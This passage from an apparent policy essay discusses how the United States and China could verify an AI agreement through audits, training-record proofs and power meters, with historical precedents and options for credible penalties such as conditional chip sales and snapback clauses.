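Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The methods described in earlier sections fit under these headings roughly as follows:

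| Approach | Methods that fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Audits, visits, interviews with staff | The host may coach staff or prepare the site |
| Proof | Hashes of training records, recomputing parts of a run | A proof covers only the work in the record |
| Infrastructure | Power meters, network devices, counters in chips | Both sides have to trust the equipment |

Combining these methods helps because each can check something the others depend on. For example, recomputing part of a training record can resolve an alarm from a power meter, but someone still has to visit the site to confirm that no power cable bypasses the meter.

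None of the three approaches removes the need to find undeclared facilities. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Their paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but it gives officials options that researchers from both countries have already discussed, which could save time if the dialogue ever reaches verification.

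### Past cooperation between the two countries

China and the United States have only a short record of inspection and technical cooperation. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on accounting for nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for this at an institute in Beijing. The programme collapsed the next year, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Joint AI research would be just as exposed to a spying scandal, so it would be safer to start with public models and equipment that neither side considers secret.

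A dispute over company audits ended better. For years, China refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets among other reasons. In 2020 the US passed a law that would ban trading in those companies' shares if China blocked inspections for three years in a row. In 2022 China let American inspectors examine the audit files in Hong Kong, and the US regulator reported full access.

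Auditors' files are much less sensitive than a frontier model's training records, but Beijing accepted foreign inspection of private companies once refusing would bring a large penalty on a known date. The penalty was also believable because Congress had already written it into law and American investors could buy other shares.

### Preparing before there is a treaty

Seismologists began designing a network to monitor a complete nuclear test ban long before governments agreed to the ban. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts, which ran international trials of data exchange in 1984 and 1991 and began a larger trial in 1995. By the time governments finished the treaty in 1996, engineers knew how to run much of the network.

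Some AI developers want to start similar work. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Shih and colleagues discuss research that both countries could trust. Such research is harder than sharing a finished device, because each side needs to understand the design well enough to look for hidden functions. It would help if each country built its own version from a common specification and then tried to break the other's.

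Companies could also publish more figures. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls on developers to resume sharing technical details, including training compute. It considers the commercial and geopolitical concerns manageable because leading companies in both countries probably already know most of the general figures. Published totals would be unverified declarations, but inspectors could later compare them with chip sales and power use.

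The two sides could agree on small trials in the AI dialogue without negotiating limits. Bessent already expects the dialogue to cover methods of testing models before release. They could also send practice messages through the incident channel and ask technical teams to calibrate the same power meter on a cluster in each country. They are unlikely to agree on inspecting a military data center if they can't agree on where to connect a meter.

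### Which penalties are credible

If China broke an AI agreement, the United States couldn't punish it with chip restrictions that are already in place. American companies design most of the best chips, and Washington denies China the most advanced ones. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence, and that Bessent has seen few orders for it because China is building up its own chip industry. On 16 November Washington also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers.

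Chip supply would work better as a reward that a violator could lose. The United States might allow larger sales while inspections continued and stop those sales if China blocked a visit. But chips already delivered would keep working. If China bought 20,000 a month for a year, it would have 240,000 when sales stopped, enough for five of the 48,000-chip clusters in the earlier example. Rented computing is easier to withdraw, because the owner of a foreign data center can end a customer's access the same day.

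China has similar leverage over the United States through critical minerals. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the latest chip rules. If both governments use these controls in ordinary trade disputes, neither can easily tell whether a new restriction is a penalty for breaking the AI agreement. To avoid this confusion, they would have to set aside a specific quantity of chips or minerals whose delivery depended only on inspections.

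The 2015 Iran agreement shows how to make a penalty automatic. If one of the parties formally complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member's veto would therefore bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but Iran didn't restore the inspectors' access.

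An AI agreement could use shorter periods. Licences for the reserved chips might last one month and renew only if inspectors had received the access they were due. A government that blocked a visit would lose its next delivery without anyone having to prove a secret training run or win a vote. The government would also need a quick way to appeal, since a flooded road or a broken meter could stop a visit too.

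Ending the agreement is the easiest threat to carry out, and it would hurt a violator that valued the warning it received under the agreement. But the complying state would lose its inspections too, as happened with the INF Treaty. A smaller response would be for the complying state to start a large training run of its own and declare it. The reference agreement would allow this, and the run would deny the violator some of the advantage it had hoped to gain in secret. To make the threat believable, the complying state would need enough spare chips, electricity and engineers to start within days.
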